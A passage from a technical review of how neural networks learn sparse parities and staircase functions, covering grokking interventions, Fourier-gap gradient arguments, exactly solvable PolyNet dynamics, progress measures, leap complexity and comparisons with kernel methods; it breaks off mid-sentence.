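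Two of the seven account for most of the gain. One keeps only the strongest 35% of the connections from the input and revises the selection every ten epochs. The other raises the threshold of neurons that are active on too many examples and lowers it for neurons that are active on too few. With both, the network reached perfect test accuracy at epoch 22, compared with epoch 43 with pruning alone and epoch 69 with threshold adjustment alone.

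These are interventions, so they provide stronger evidence that sparsity helps a network generalise than the timing of weight growth does. However, the pruning removes connections, while the subnetworks of Merrill and colleagues consist of neurons, so the two findings are not about exactly the same thing.

Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob (2025), in *Egalitarian Gradient Descent*, instead change the gradient itself. They argue that grokking arises because training moves much faster in some directions than in others. In their simplest example, the remaining error in a slow direction is multiplied by 1 − ηε at each step, where η is the learning rate and ε measures how weak the direction is. With η = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, halving the error takes about 693 steps. If training moves equally fast in every direction, the factor is 1 − η, and halving the error takes 7 steps.

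The method rescales each layer's gradient to equalise these speeds. On both sparse parities and modular addition, test accuracy rose much sooner than with ordinary SGD. The length of the delay therefore depends partly on the training method, even when the function and the examples stay the same.

### When more examples slow training down

With a fixed number of training steps, more data does not always help. Edelman and colleagues found that in some experiments, networks succeeded with a moderate number of examples, failed with more, and succeeded again with many more. They did not explain this, but noticed that the dataset sizes at which it happened depended on weight decay.

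Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, found a clearer effect in Transformers, although the parities were not sparse, because about half of the bits were relevant. The table gives training and test accuracy in per cent. In the first column of results, training was limited to 10,000 steps. In the other two, the limit grew in proportion to the number of examples, so that each example appeared about 320 times.

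| Training examples | 9 of 18 bits, 10,000 steps (training / test) | 9 of 18 bits, scaled steps (training / test) | 11 of 22 bits, scaled steps (training / test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3 / 53.7 | 81.7 / 49.4 | 83.1 / 49.5 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 / 75.7 | 86.7 / 70.5 | 82.2 / 50.6 |
| 24,000 | 59.4 / 54.9 | 79.2 / 61.0 | 90.4 / 59.7 |
| 80,000 | 50.6 / 50.1 | 100 / 100 | 87.6 / 60.0 |
| 240,000 | – | 100 / 100 | 77.1 / 70.2 |
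| New examples at every step | 50.0 / 50.0 | – | – |

With 10,000 steps, the Transformer got its best test result from 8,000 examples. It memorised the training set when given 2,400 examples and could not fit it when given 80,000. Ten times as many steps brought perfect accuracy on the larger set, so that set was no less informative. For 22 bits, however, training accuracy was lower with 240,000 examples than with 24,000, despite ten times as many steps.

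Paren suggests that more varied examples make the useful part of each gradient harder to separate from noise, but did not measure this. In the same study, ordinary networks without attention improved steadily with more data, reliably learning parities on up to 16 bits from 8,000 examples and on up to 22 bits from 80,000. The difference may not be due to attention, since the Transformers also had about 35 times as many weights and used different training settings.

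The Transformers learned most slowly with online training. After 10,000 steps, they still had not learned parities with as few as 12 input bits, for which there are only 924 candidates. In that experiment, a long plateau reflected both how the examples were presented and how hard the function was to find.

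## What builds up in the weights before accuracy improves

If networks do not find sparse parities by luck, their weights must be moving in a useful direction while accuracy stays at 50%. Barak and colleagues traced this movement to the gradient. Although no relevant bit predicts the label on its own, the gradient can be larger on the weight of a relevant bit than on that of an irrelevant one from the first step.

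### The first gradient

Take a single ReLU neuron with an odd number n of inputs and all its weights equal to 1. It outputs the sum of the bits when that sum is positive, and 0 otherwise. Let the loss be the correlation loss, −y times the output, where y is the label. This loss falls as the output and the label become more correlated.

A small increase in the weight on bit i changes the output only when the sum is positive, and the change is then proportional to xᵢ. The average gradient on that weight is therefore

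−(average of y · xᵢ · h(x))

where h(x) is 1 when more than half of the bits are +1, and 0 otherwise.

The label y is the product of the k relevant bits. If bit i is one of them, xᵢ appears twice in y · xᵢ and cancels, leaving the product of the other k − 1 relevant bits. If bit i is irrelevant, y · xᵢ is a product of k + 1 different bits. Apart from the minus sign, the gradient is therefore a Fourier coefficient of h on k − 1 bits for a relevant weight and on k + 1 bits for an irrelevant one.

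Since h equals (1 + majority)/2, these coefficients are half those of the majority vote, which have an exact formula. For five bits, the majority vote has a coefficient of 3/8 on each single bit and −1/8 on each set of three. For a two-bit parity among five bits, the gradient is therefore −3/16 on the two relevant weights and +1/16 on the other three. A gradient descent step raises each relevant weight three times as much as it lowers each irrelevant one.

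The Fourier gap is how much the gradient on relevant bits exceeds the gradient on irrelevant ones, ignoring signs. For this neuron and an even k, the relevant gradient is (n − k)/(k − 1) times as large as the irrelevant one, so the ratio improves as n grows, but both gradients shrink. The majority vote is symmetric in its bits, so it has the same coefficient on every set of k − 1 bits, and the squares of all its coefficients sum to 1. Since there are roughly nᵏ⁻¹ such sets, these coefficients can't be much larger than n⁻⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ᐟ². The exact formula gives a gap of that order.

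An average over B examples has noise of order 1/√B, so measuring the gap takes about nᵏ⁻¹ examples. With k = 4 and n = 101, the gradient is about 0.0004 on a relevant weight and 0.000012 on an irrelevant one. The noise matches the relevant gradient at about 3 million examples and falls to a fifth of it at about 77 million. There are 4.1 million possible sets of four bits, so using the gradient does not avoid the lower bound on queries. But the gradient can identify each relevant bit separately, unlike the accuracy of a candidate set.

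For odd k, this neuron has no gap. Flipping every bit flips the majority, so its coefficients on even numbers of bits are zero, and the gradient vanishes on every weight. A large enough bias, which is a constant added to the neuron's sum, breaks the symmetry. ReLU networks need biases to learn three-bit parities.

### What the proof covers

Barak and colleagues proved that SGD trains a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons to learn any parity with even k, if n is odd and large enough compared with k. The starting weights are +1 or −1 at random, the number of neurons depends on k and the target error but not on n, and each batch contains about nᵏ examples.

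In the proof, the network finds the relevant bits entirely in the first training step. Weight decay erases the starting weights, and a large learning rate replaces them with the gradient. In the neurons that the proof relies on, the weights on the relevant bits are then close to 1/(2k) and those on the irrelevant bits are close to zero. After that, training changes only the weights that combine the neurons into an output, which is an easy problem because the loss is convex in those weights.

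The batch must be about n times larger than the gap alone requires, because small errors on n irrelevant weights add up in the neuron's sum. Kou and colleagues avoided this extra factor because sign SGD discards small gradient entries.

Because the relevant bits emerge in a single step, the proof shows that the gradient contains the necessary information, but not that an ordinary network trained on small batches collects it over thousands of steps.

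### Many small steps

For small batches, Barak and colleagues give an informal argument. Suppose that each step moves a relevant weight by a small constant amount β, the drift, plus random noise of typical size σ. After t steps, the drift has added up to βt. The noise has partly cancelled itself out and amounts to about σ√t. With β = 0.01 and σ = 1, the totals are:

| Steps | Total drift | Typical noise |
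|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

The weak but consistent drift overtakes the noise after about (σ/β)² steps, and in this picture the plateau is the time before that happens. Larger batches reduce the noise in each step, so training needs fewer steps, but the total number of examples stays about the same.

This account treats the gradient as if the weights stayed at their initial values. But each step changes the next gradient, which may weaken the signal or can also strengthen it. In ten runs with a single sine neuron, the Fourier gap grew during training. Plots of the weights fit the general account. In both a sine neuron and a network of ten ReLU neurons, the relevant weights separated from the others while the loss was flat, and the loss improved only once they were larger than all the irrelevant ones.

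### How much depends on the starting weights

Networks usually start from weights drawn from a bell curve or a uniform range, and there is no general proof that such weights give a sufficient gap. Barak and colleagues calculated the gaps exactly for n = 15 by averaging over all 32,768 inputs. A fair share of random starting weights had gaps comparable to the majority function's. Their test was slightly easier to meet than the definition, since only one relevant bit had to stand out from the irrelevant ones.

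For large k, the choice of starting weights matters a great deal. In *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, Shoshani and Shamir (2025) studied ReLU networks with Gaussian starting weights, trained on the correlation loss with random noise added to every step. They proved that for a neuron with these weights, the squared Fourier coefficient on any given set of k bits averages less than 6e⁻ᵏᐟ⁴. The drift is therefore exponentially small in k, and the weights move mostly at random unless training lasts exponentially long. If all the weights are equal in size, however, the coefficient on the full set of n bits shrinks only to about 1/√n. A proof for weights of +1 and −1 therefore can't be applied directly to ordinary starting weights when k is large.

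Shoshani and Shamir's result applies to every individual parity, whereas the query bound only guarantees that a learner fails on some of them. Their result is still consistent with the successful experiments. For 100 neurons and 2,000 input bits, with a million steps and noise of standard deviation 1, the theorem requires about 1,990 relevant bits. At k = 3, its bound on the squared coefficient is 2.8, which rules nothing out because the squared coefficient can't exceed 1.

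### A network that can be solved exactly

Barak and colleagues designed a network, the disjoint-PolyNet, whose training they could follow with exact equations. It divides the n bits into k equal blocks, computes a weighted sum of each block, and multiplies the k sums together. The parity must have exactly one relevant bit in each block. This narrows the possibilities, but three blocks of 10,000 bits still allow 10¹² parities.

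Take that case, with k = 3, all weights starting at 1, and the correlation loss.

1. The gradient on a weight in the first block is minus the average of y, times that weight's bit, times the sums of the other two blocks. Multiplying out the two sums gives terms with one bit from each block. A term has a nonzero average only if all three of its bits are the relevant ones. The gradient is therefore exactly zero on every irrelevant weight. On the relevant weight it is −v₂v₃, where v₂ and v₃ are the relevant weights of the other blocks.

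2. Suppose training uses exact gradients and infinitely small steps. The three relevant weights start out equal and stay equal, so each has the same value v, which obeys dv/dt = v².

3. The rate of change of 1/v is −(dv/dt)/v², which equals −1. Since 1/v starts at 1, it equals 1 − t at time t, so v = 1/(1 − t). The weight reaches 2 at t = 1/2 and 10 at t = 0.9, and it grows without limit as t approaches 1.

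4. Each block's sum consists of the relevant bit times v, plus the total of 9,999 irrelevant bits, which is typically about 100 in size. If that total is smaller than v, the sum has the same sign as the relevant bit. If it is larger, the signs agree only half the time. Let q be the probability that it is smaller. Then q is also the correlation between the sign of the sum and the relevant bit. The blocks are independent, so the prediction has correlation q³ with the label, and the accuracy is 1/2 + q³/2.

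5. While v is small, q is about 0.008v. Halfway through training v is 2, so q is about 0.016 and q³ about 4 in a million. The accuracy is then about two in a million above chance, although the relevant weights have doubled.

6. The error falls below 49% when q³ reaches 0.02, which requires q = 0.27 and v of about 35. That happens at t = 1 − 1/35, or 97% of the way through.

| Time t | Relevant weight v | Accuracy |
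|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50.00003% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50.0002% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 50.03% |
| 0.971 | 35 | 51% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 66% |
| 0.995 | 200 | 93% |
| 0.9967 | 300 | 99.6% |

Only the test inputs in this calculation are random. The weight follows a smooth curve, but accuracy plateaus and then rises suddenly because the weight grows faster the larger it is, and because accuracy depends on the cube of a quantity that is tiny until v is comparable to 100.

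Even the average loss, which equals −v³, falls from −1 to −8 in the first half of training. But the losses on individual examples are about a million in size, some positive and some negative, so telling an average of −8 from zero would take more than 15 billion examples. The progress is hidden in the sense that no practical test of the outputs would reveal it, although inspecting the right weight would.

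The shape of the curve depends on k. With two blocks, the equation is dv/dt = v, so v grows exponentially, and the error stays above 49% for about half the time needed to reach 99% accuracy. With four blocks, it stays there for 99.96% of the time. Barak and colleagues proved that for any k of at least 3, the share of time spent off the plateau shrinks in proportion to (n/k)¹⁻ᵏᐟ² as the blocks get larger.

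They also proved that this network learns from noisy gradients with batches of any size, even single examples, in about (n/k)²ᵏ⁻¹ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. The proof makes the random-walk argument exact by setting the learning rate so that noise almost certainly never moves a weight by more than 1/2 in total, while the drift on the relevant weights accumulates. The guarantee holds for the half of random +1 and −1 starting weights in which the product of the relevant weights is positive. The proof shows that small batches can work, but it doesn't show that they are efficient, because the number of steps is far above the lower bound.

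Similar equations describe some ordinary networks fairly well. Turnbull, Ottlik and Simon proposed a system with only a few variables in *A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs* (October 2026). When the target is the product of two inputs, the system has three variables, which represent the weight on each input and the output weight. Each grows in proportion to the product of the other two, and growth slows as the remaining error shrinks. The loss curves of real networks with one hidden layer roughly followed the predictions, including plateaus and drops at about the right times.

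That agreement has no rigorous derivation, and the inputs were normally distributed numbers instead of bits. The equations also treat all neurons as interchangeable. Turnbull and colleagues found the equations less accurate on targets for which individual neurons specialise strongly, and networks trained on sparse parities do develop specialised neurons.

### Progress measures

A progress measure is a number computed from the state of training that predicts how much longer training will take to succeed. Barak and colleagues considered several for parities, including the Fourier gap, the size of the relevant weights, and the largest distance any weight has moved from its starting value. The last can be computed without knowing which bits are relevant, but it also grows when weights move at random, so it is informative only when compared with what noise alone would produce. In their plots it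 was clearly distinguishable from the largest of n unbiased random walks, even during the plateau. They did not measure how precisely it predicts the remaining time.

The definition of a progress measure is so broad that elapsed time can qualify, an objection that proponents of such measures raise themselves. For example, a program could test the 19,600 sets of three bits out of 50 in a fixed order. After 10,000 failures, it would have 9,600 sets left and need about 4,800 more tests on average. The step count predicts the remaining time, even though the program has learned nothing about any individual bit. Finding a progress measure is therefore not enough to show that a network is gradually assembling a solution.

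The paper uses progress measures only to rule out memoryless random search. A program that picks a set at random each time, with no memory of earlier picks, still needs 19,600 more tests on average after 10,000 failures. No progress measure can exist for such a program, so finding one for a network shows that the network is not searching this way. The evidence that networks use the Fourier gap has to come from the gradient calculations and from tracking the relevant weights.

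Researchers found these early measures by hand, by working out what a solution looks like. *Latent State Models of Training Dynamics* (2023) automates the search by computing many statistics of a network during training and looking for structure among them. In its grokking experiments, some runs passed through detour states that delayed generalisation. This approach could help where nobody knows the solution in advance, though it does not show what the network is computing in each state.

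### Width as a substitute for precision

*Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, October 2026) proposes a measure of how varied a network's neurons are. This measure, called effective width, is the number of distinct functions needed to approximate all the neurons' outputs by weighted sums. A thousand identical neurons have an effective width of 1.

Singh and colleagues' lower bound applies to an idealised learner that receives each gradient entry with an error of up to τ and leaves its weights unchanged if every entry reads as zero. If the effective width is too small, all entries can read as zero for more than one parity, and the weights never change. The minimum effective width for a k-bit parity is about nᵏ⁻¹τ², ignoring logarithmic factors and the signs of the weights. When they took the signs into account, they could prove only a minimum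 about n times smaller.

With N examples, τ is about 1/√N, so the bound suggests that

effective width × examples ≈ nᵏ⁻¹

For k = 3 and n = 100, the product is about 10,000. The majority neuron is one extreme, since it has hardly any variety and needs very precise gradients. At the other extreme, a network has a separate neuron for every set of k − 1 bits, and coarse gradients are enough to identify the target. Between the two, when each neuron combines a limited group of bits, the required precision falls gradually as width increases. Training may therefore need a much more varied network, or many more examples, to find a parity that a handful of neurons can represent.

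Applying this to whole training runs assumes that information from successive steps adds up even though the weights keep changing. Singh and colleagues tested this assumption with k = 3 and n from 5 to 11. They estimated the effective width at every step and added up the estimates. The total needed for high accuracy grew roughly as n², as predicted, but this is a weak test of the exponent because n² grows less than fivefold over that range.

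The objection about elapsed time also applies here, because a running total can only increase. A more informative result is that the totals depended less on the scale of the starting weights than the effective width at any one moment did. The study supports the idea that a network accumulates information during a plateau, but it does not establish that small-batch SGD does so as efficiently as plain averaging would.

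### Networks with no plateau

Progress towards learning a parity sometimes shows in the error early in training. Barak and colleagues trained wide networks, with 100 or 1,000 neurons that each raise their weighted sum to the k-th power. On parities of 3 bits out of 50, their error began to fall early and declined roughly linearly, faster with more neurons and larger batches. But the error of ReLU networks went through plateaus at every batch size.

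The output of the networks without a plateau can contain a small multiple of the complete three-bit parity, mixed with other terms that act as noise, so these networks do not have to find the bits one after another. Accuracy rises as the parity's share of the output increases. In the disjoint-PolyNet, the correlation with the label also passes through every value between 0 and 1, but very quickly.

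Barak and colleagues left open why progress is visible in these particular networks. But both kinds of network learn the same function under the same lower bound on queries, so a long plateau cannot be an unavoidable consequence of learning a sparse parity. It also depends on how the network turns what it has accumulated into predictions.

### Layers that are useless on their own

Algorithms with several steps are the other hard case. In a network whose neurons square their weighted sums, one layer can produce products of two bits, such as x₁x₂ and x₃x₄, and a second can multiply these to give the four-bit parity x₁x₂x₃x₄. The first layer's products have no correlation with the label, so producing them doesn't reduce the loss until the second layer combines them correctly.

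Suppose we train the first layer alone by attaching a simple output to it. The gradient on the weight for bit i is proportional to the average of y · xᵢ · (w · x), where w · x is the neuron's weighted sum. Multiplying xᵢ by that sum gives products of at most two bits, all of which have zero correlation with y, a product of four bits. The gradient is therefore exactly zero, so more examples or longer training would not help.

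Training both layers together adds a factor to the gradient, because a small change in a first-layer neuron then affects the output through the second layer. The size of that effect depends on the second layer's own weighted sum, which already contains products of two bits. The gradient can therefore contain products of four bits, including the one that matches the label.

Barak and colleagues tested whether this possibility is enough in practice. They trained networks with two squaring layers, the first with two neurons and the second with one, on parities of up to four bits out of 10, 20 or 30. All ten runs in each setting reached 100% accuracy within 20,000 steps. With three squaring layers, networks learned parities of up to six bits within 50,000 steps, and some of seven and eight bits within 500,000. They also confirmed that networks with too few layers to represent a parity failed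 to learn it.

These experiments are small and come without a proof, but they bear directly on the argument that half of a short algorithm is useless. In them, the first half is useless by itself, and a method that has to perfect it before starting on the second half gets no signal. SGD can still build both halves at once, because even an imperfect second layer gives the first layer a direction in which to improve.

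## Staircase functions and leap complexity

Knowing nine of the ten bits in a parity does not help to predict it, but adding a few terms to the target function can change that. In 2021, Abbe and colleagues trained the same network on two functions of 30 bits. One was the ten-bit parity x₁x₂…x₁₀. The other was a staircase function, a sum in which each term has one more bit than the term before:

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂…x₁₀

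The staircase's last term is the same ten-bit parity. The network was a ResNet with five layers of 40 ReLU neurons, in which each layer adds its output to its input. With identical settings, SGD learned the staircase almost perfectly and made no progress on the parity alone. During the successful run, the Fourier coefficients of the network's output rose in order, from x₁ up to the ten-bit monomial.

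The staircase was easier to learn than the parity, even though it takes longer to describe. Specifying the parity means naming 10 bits out of 30, which takes 25 binary digits. The staircase also depends on the order of those bits, so there are about 10¹⁴ possible staircases, and specifying one takes 47 binary digits.

Unlike a ten-bit parity, the staircase has partial solutions. A learner could find it by testing whether each bit correlates with the label, then whether the product of x₁ and each remaining bit does, and so on. That takes at most 30 + 29 + … + 21 = 255 tests, while there are 30 million possible ten-bit parities.

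### How one term exposes the next bit

Gradient descent does not run these tests one by one, but its updates have a similar effect. Take a neuron with the weighted sum s = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ and the output s + s²/2 + s³/6. The target is y = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, all weights start at zero, and training uses the correlation loss. Each weight wᵢ then grows at a rate equal to the average of y · xᵢ · (1 + s + s²/2). Multiplying this out and dropping every product that averages to zero gives these rates:

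| Weight | Rate of growth |
|---|---|
| w₁ | 1 + w₂ + w₂w₃ + half the sum of all squared weights |
| w₂ | w₁(1 + w₂ + w₃) |
| w₃ | w₁(w₂ + w₃) |
| wᵢ for an irrelevant bit | w₁wᵢ |

At first, only w₁ grows. Once w₁ is above zero, w₂ starts to grow, and once both are above zero, w₃ starts to grow. After a short time t, the three weights are about t, t²/2 and t⁴/8, or 0.1, 0.005 and 0.0000125 at t = 0.1. The irrelevant weights stay at zero.

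Without the middle term, the target is x₁ + x₁x₂x₃, and the weights w₂ and w₃ both grow at the rate w₁(w₂ + w₃). If both start at zero, they stay at zero however large w₁ becomes. If they start at small random values, they can grow, but only at a rate proportional to those values. Starting weights are typically about 1/√n in size, so the missing term slows learning more as n increases.

### Staircases, merged staircases and the leap

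Abbe and colleagues have published three definitions, each more general than the last.

A function has the staircase property if each of its monomials with two or more bits extends another of its monomials by exactly one bit. The function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₃ + x₃x₄ qualifies because it consists of two staircases, x₁ + x₁x₂ and x₃ + x₃x₄.

A function has the merged-staircase property if one can order its monomials so that each adds at most one bit not seen in the earlier ones. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022) introduced this condition in *The merged-staircase property*. The function x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ satisfies it because each of the first four monomials adds one bit and the last adds none. But the function lacks the plain staircase property because it has no three-bit monomial.

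The leap measures how far a function is from having the staircase property. It is the largest number of new bits a learner must find at once when it takes the monomials in the order that keeps this number smallest. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz defined it in *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023) to put staircases and parities on one scale.

We can check whether the leap is at most L by starting with no known bits and repeatedly taking any monomial with at most L unknown bits, then marking its bits as known. If this uses up all the monomials, the leap is at most L. The order of eligible monomials doesn't matter, because marking more bits as known never increases the number of unknown bits in the remaining monomials.

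The functions in this table all depend on the same four bits:

| Function | New bits, in the best order | Leap |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 1, 1, 2 | 2 |
| x₁ + x₂ + x₂x₃x₄ | 1, 1, 2 | 2 |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄ | 3, 1 | 3 |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 4 | 4 |

In both x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ and x₁ + x₂ + x₂x₃x₄, bits 3 and 4 appear only in the last monomial, so every ordering of the monomials introduces them at the same time. In x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄, the first monomial in either order introduces three bits and the second introduces one. A k-sparse parity has leap k, the largest possible for a function of k bits.

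### Building a staircase one neuron at a time

The first theorem, from 2021, covers any function with the staircase property. If the function has m monomials and every nonzero coefficient is between 1/M and M in size, a regular network can learn it to any desired accuracy. Training time and the number of examples grow at most polynomially in n, m and M. Unlike the later theorems, this one allows as many as n relevant bits.

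A regular network has layers that are wired and initialised symmetrically. This definition excludes networks built by hand to run another algorithm, like those of Abbe and Sandon.

However, the training in this theorem is unusual. Each neuron squares its weighted sum and adds a constant, and the network outputs the sum of all the neurons. The connections are random and very sparse. All weights start at zero, and the neurons are trained one at a time. For each neuron, the algorithm randomly perturbs the weights, runs SGD on those weights alone, and then sets the small ones back to zero.

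Because the wiring is so sparse, a neuron almost never has more than two inputs that carry a signal. It can multiply those two, since for bits written as +1 and −1

x₁x₂ = (x₁ + x₂)²/2 − 1

Abbe and colleagues go through the process for x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃:

1. A neuron connected to x₂ and to a constant input could output x₂. But x₂ has no correlation with the target, so producing it would not lower the error, and the neuron stays silent.

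2. The first neuron connected to x₁ and the constant learns to output x₁. The part of the target still to be learned is x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃.

3. A later neuron, connected to the neuron from step 2 and to x₂, learns x₁x₂. That leaves x₁x₂x₃, which another neuron builds from x₁x₂ and x₃.

Training one layer at a time works here, unlike on a four-bit parity, because every intermediate product is itself part of the target.

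Abbe and colleagues conjectured that ordinary ReLU ResNets trained by SGD can learn these functions efficiently too. The 30-bit experiment supports this, but it cannot show how the amount of training required grows with n.

Abbe and colleagues also conjectured that the staircase's low-degree terms are necessary for gradient descent. Suppose the terms start at x₁x₂…xⱼ and run up to the product of all n bits. An SQ algorithm can start from the top monomial, which is known in advance because it contains every bit, and work downwards by testing which single bit to drop. They expect regular networks trained by gradient descent to fail on this function if both j and n − j grow with n.

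### A condition that is necessary and nearly sufficient

The 2022 paper addresses a more precise question about more ordinary networks, which are wide, have one hidden layer, and are trained online in small steps. The question is which functions of k bits these networks can learn from a number of examples proportional to n, where k stays fixed as n grows.

Abbe and colleagues analyzed training when the number of input bits, n, is very large. As n grows, the starting weight on each relevant bit, about 1/√n, shrinks to zero, and the many irrelevant bits together act like a single source of Gaussian noise. Training then follows equations that involve only the k relevant bits, with every relevant weight starting at exactly zero. The network can learn the function from a number of examples proportional to n if and only if these equations can bring the error as close to zero as desired.

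Without the merged-staircase property, the error stays above some positive constant for every choice of learning rates and weight decay. This happens because, as with x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ above, some relevant weights start at zero and the gradient never moves them.

If a function has the merged-staircase property, learning succeeds for almost all coefficients, meaning that coefficients drawn at random from a continuous range have zero probability of being an exception. The proof uses neurons that raise 1 plus their weighted sum to the power 2⁸ᵏ, where k is the number of relevant bits. For three relevant bits, this exponent is more than 16 million. For a single staircase such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, learning succeeds whenever every coefficient is nonzero, and a wide range of smooth neurons can be used.

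These theorems describe how the number of examples grows with n, but they do not give a practical estimate of that number. It is a constant times n, and for single staircases Abbe and colleagues' proof method gives a constant that grows like e to the power eᵏ, which is about 5 × 10²³ for k = 4.

### Symmetric exceptions

The known exceptions are symmetric functions. For example, x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₃ + x₃x₄ stays the same when bits 1 and 2 are swapped with bits 3 and 4. Since all relevant weights start at zero, each neuron's weights on x₁ and x₃ remain equal throughout training, and so do its weights on x₂ and x₄. The network therefore gives x₁x₂ and x₁x₄ the same coefficient, although the target has 1 for x₁x₂ and 0 for x₁x₄. Its best possible fit has a coefficient of 1/2 for both.

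The 2021 theorem does cover this function. Each neuron in that network has at most two active inputs, so it can learn x₁x₂ without treating x₄ the same way as x₂.

Some simple and useful rules have such symmetries. For example, "return x₂ if x₁ is +1, and x₃ otherwise" is the function

(x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂ − x₁x₃) / 2

The rule has leap 1, so it does have partial solutions. But flipping x₁ while swapping x₂ with x₃ leaves the rule unchanged. In the equations for very large n, the effects of x₂ and x₃ on the weight on x₁ therefore cancel, and that weight stays at zero.

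A slight asymmetry removes the obstacle. In simulations of the equations, Abbe and colleagues found that training did not reach zero error on x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂x₃, but did on x₁ + 0.99x₂ + 1.01x₃ + x₁x₂x₃. When n is finite, random starting weights also break the symmetry. In 2023, Abbe and colleagues conjectured that in this case, learning symmetric functions of leap 1 requires only some extra logarithmic factors.

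When n is finite, a missing step delays learning but doesn't prevent it. With n = 100 and 100 neurons, SGD got past the missing step in x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ after about n², or 10,000, examples. With two steps missing, in x₁ + x₁x₂x₃x₄, it needed about n²·⁷, or 250,000. Under the equations for very large n, both runs would stay stuck forever.

### The cost of a leap

In their 2023 paper, Abbe and colleagues conjecture that online SGD needs about nᴸ⁻¹ steps to learn a function of a fixed number of bits with leap L, or about n steps if L is 1, ignoring logarithmic factors. The conjecture covers fully connected networks of moderate size, trained with squared-error loss from starting weights that favour no direction. Like the 2022 theorem, it excludes a set of coefficients that a random draw has zero probability of hitting. Reusing examples or changing the loss can alter the exponent.

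A rough calculation gives this exponent. Suppose the network has already learned the earlier bits, so the weights on them are of ordinary size. The next monomial adds L new bits, with L at least 3, and the weight on each starts at v = 1/√n.

1. The average gradient on one new weight is proportional to the product of the other L − 1 new weights. Each step therefore increases v by about ηvᴸ⁻¹, where η is the learning rate. The disjoint-PolyNet in the previous section has the same law of growth, with k in place of L.

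2. Under this law, 1/vᴸ⁻² falls at a steady rate. It starts at n⁽ᴸ⁻²⁾ᐟ², so v reaches ordinary size after T steps if ηT is about n⁽ᴸ⁻²⁾ᐟ².

3. Each step also adds random noise of about η, which builds up to η√T. To keep the noise from drowning out the starting weights, η√T must stay below 1/√n.

4. Dividing the requirement in step 2 by the limit in step 3 gives √T of at least n⁽ᴸ⁻²⁾ᐟ² × √n = n⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾ᐟ². So T is about nᴸ⁻¹.

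For L = 2, the weight grows exponentially, so ηT only has to reach about log n, which gives n steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. For L = 1, the weight grows at a constant rate and ηT can be about 1, but the noise limit still requires n steps, so a leap of 1 takes no fewer steps than a leap of 2, again ignoring logarithmic factors.

Only the number of new bits in a monomial affects how long the network takes to learn it. Bits the network has already found don't slow learning, however many there are, because their weights no longer shrink as n grows.

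Each step updates n weights per neuron, so the total work grows as nᴸ when the leap L is 2 or more. This matches a lower bound of order nᴸ on the number of queries any correlational statistical query (CSQ) learner needs.

### What the 2023 paper proved

The proof covers a much narrower case than the conjecture. It assumes Gaussian inputs instead of bits, and a network with one hidden layer of smooth neurons. Each monomial in the target must contain all the variables of the one before, and every leap must be at least 2. SGD trains only the first layer, then only the output weights. After every step of the first stage, an added rule rescales or caps the first-layer weights, which would otherwise keep growing because the output weights aren't yet being trained to correct the error.

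Under these conditions, first-layer weights on all the relevant inputs grow to a fixed size within about nᴸ⁻¹ steps, while those on irrelevant inputs barely change. For sums of plain products, such as x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃x₄, Abbe and colleagues also proved that the output weights can then fit the target if the neurons use a suitable activation function.

A related result concerns stopping training early on a single monomial. After a small fraction of the required steps (a fraction that shrinks slowly as n grows), the weights have changed by only a small part of their starting size. If the network is narrow, no choice of output weights can then bring the error noticeably below that of always outputting zero.

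The theorem gives the total time, which the largest leap determines. To show that smaller leaps take less time, Abbe and colleagues had to change the learning rate between stages and assume that the leaps increase. In their experiments, SGD passed the smaller leaps faster even with a constant learning rate, which they cannot yet explain.

### Why kernel methods cannot climb the stairs

Comparing networks with kernel methods shows how much of the saving comes from a network's ability to change its features. Like a network, a kernel method predicts with a weighted sum of features, but its features are fixed before training and it learns only the weights. Training only the output weights of a network is a simple example of a kernel method.

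Suppose such a method has q features, so its possible predictions form a space of q dimensions. There are about nᴰ/D! monomials of D bits, and they are mutually uncorrelated, which makes them perpendicular directions in the space of functions. A space of q dimensions can hold at most q perpendicular directions, so the average share of a monomial that it captures is at most q divided by the number of monomials.

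With n = 100 and D = 4, there are 3.9 million possible four-bit monomials, so capturing half of an unknown one takes almost 2 million features. It also takes almost 2 million examples, because a predictor learned from q examples combines at most q functions that do not depend on the labels.

This argument still holds if x₁, x₁x₂ and x₁x₂x₃ are added to the target, because finding x₁ does not change the kernel's features and so cannot make x₂ easier to find. The complexity of a kernel method depends on the target's degree, which is the number of bits in its largest monomial, while the complexity of SGD is conjectured to depend on the leap. The table shows the orders of growth for three targets that end in the same six-bit monomial, omitting constants and logarithmic factors.

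| Target, n = 100 | Leap | Online SGD, conjectured | Kernel method |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂…x₆ | 6 | n⁵ = 10¹⁰ | n⁶ = 10¹² |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂…x₆ | 3 | n² = 10⁴ | n⁶ = 10¹² |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁x₂…x₆ | 1 | n = 100 | n⁶ = 10¹² |

Feature learning reduces the complexity of learning a single parity by only one factor of n. Adding one term of half the parity's degree reduces the complexity for SGD by a factor of a million on this scale, but does not reduce it for the kernel method.

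### A run with leaps of 1, 4, 4 and 5

Abbe and colleagues tested the conjecture with ordinary online SGD on 100 bits. The target was

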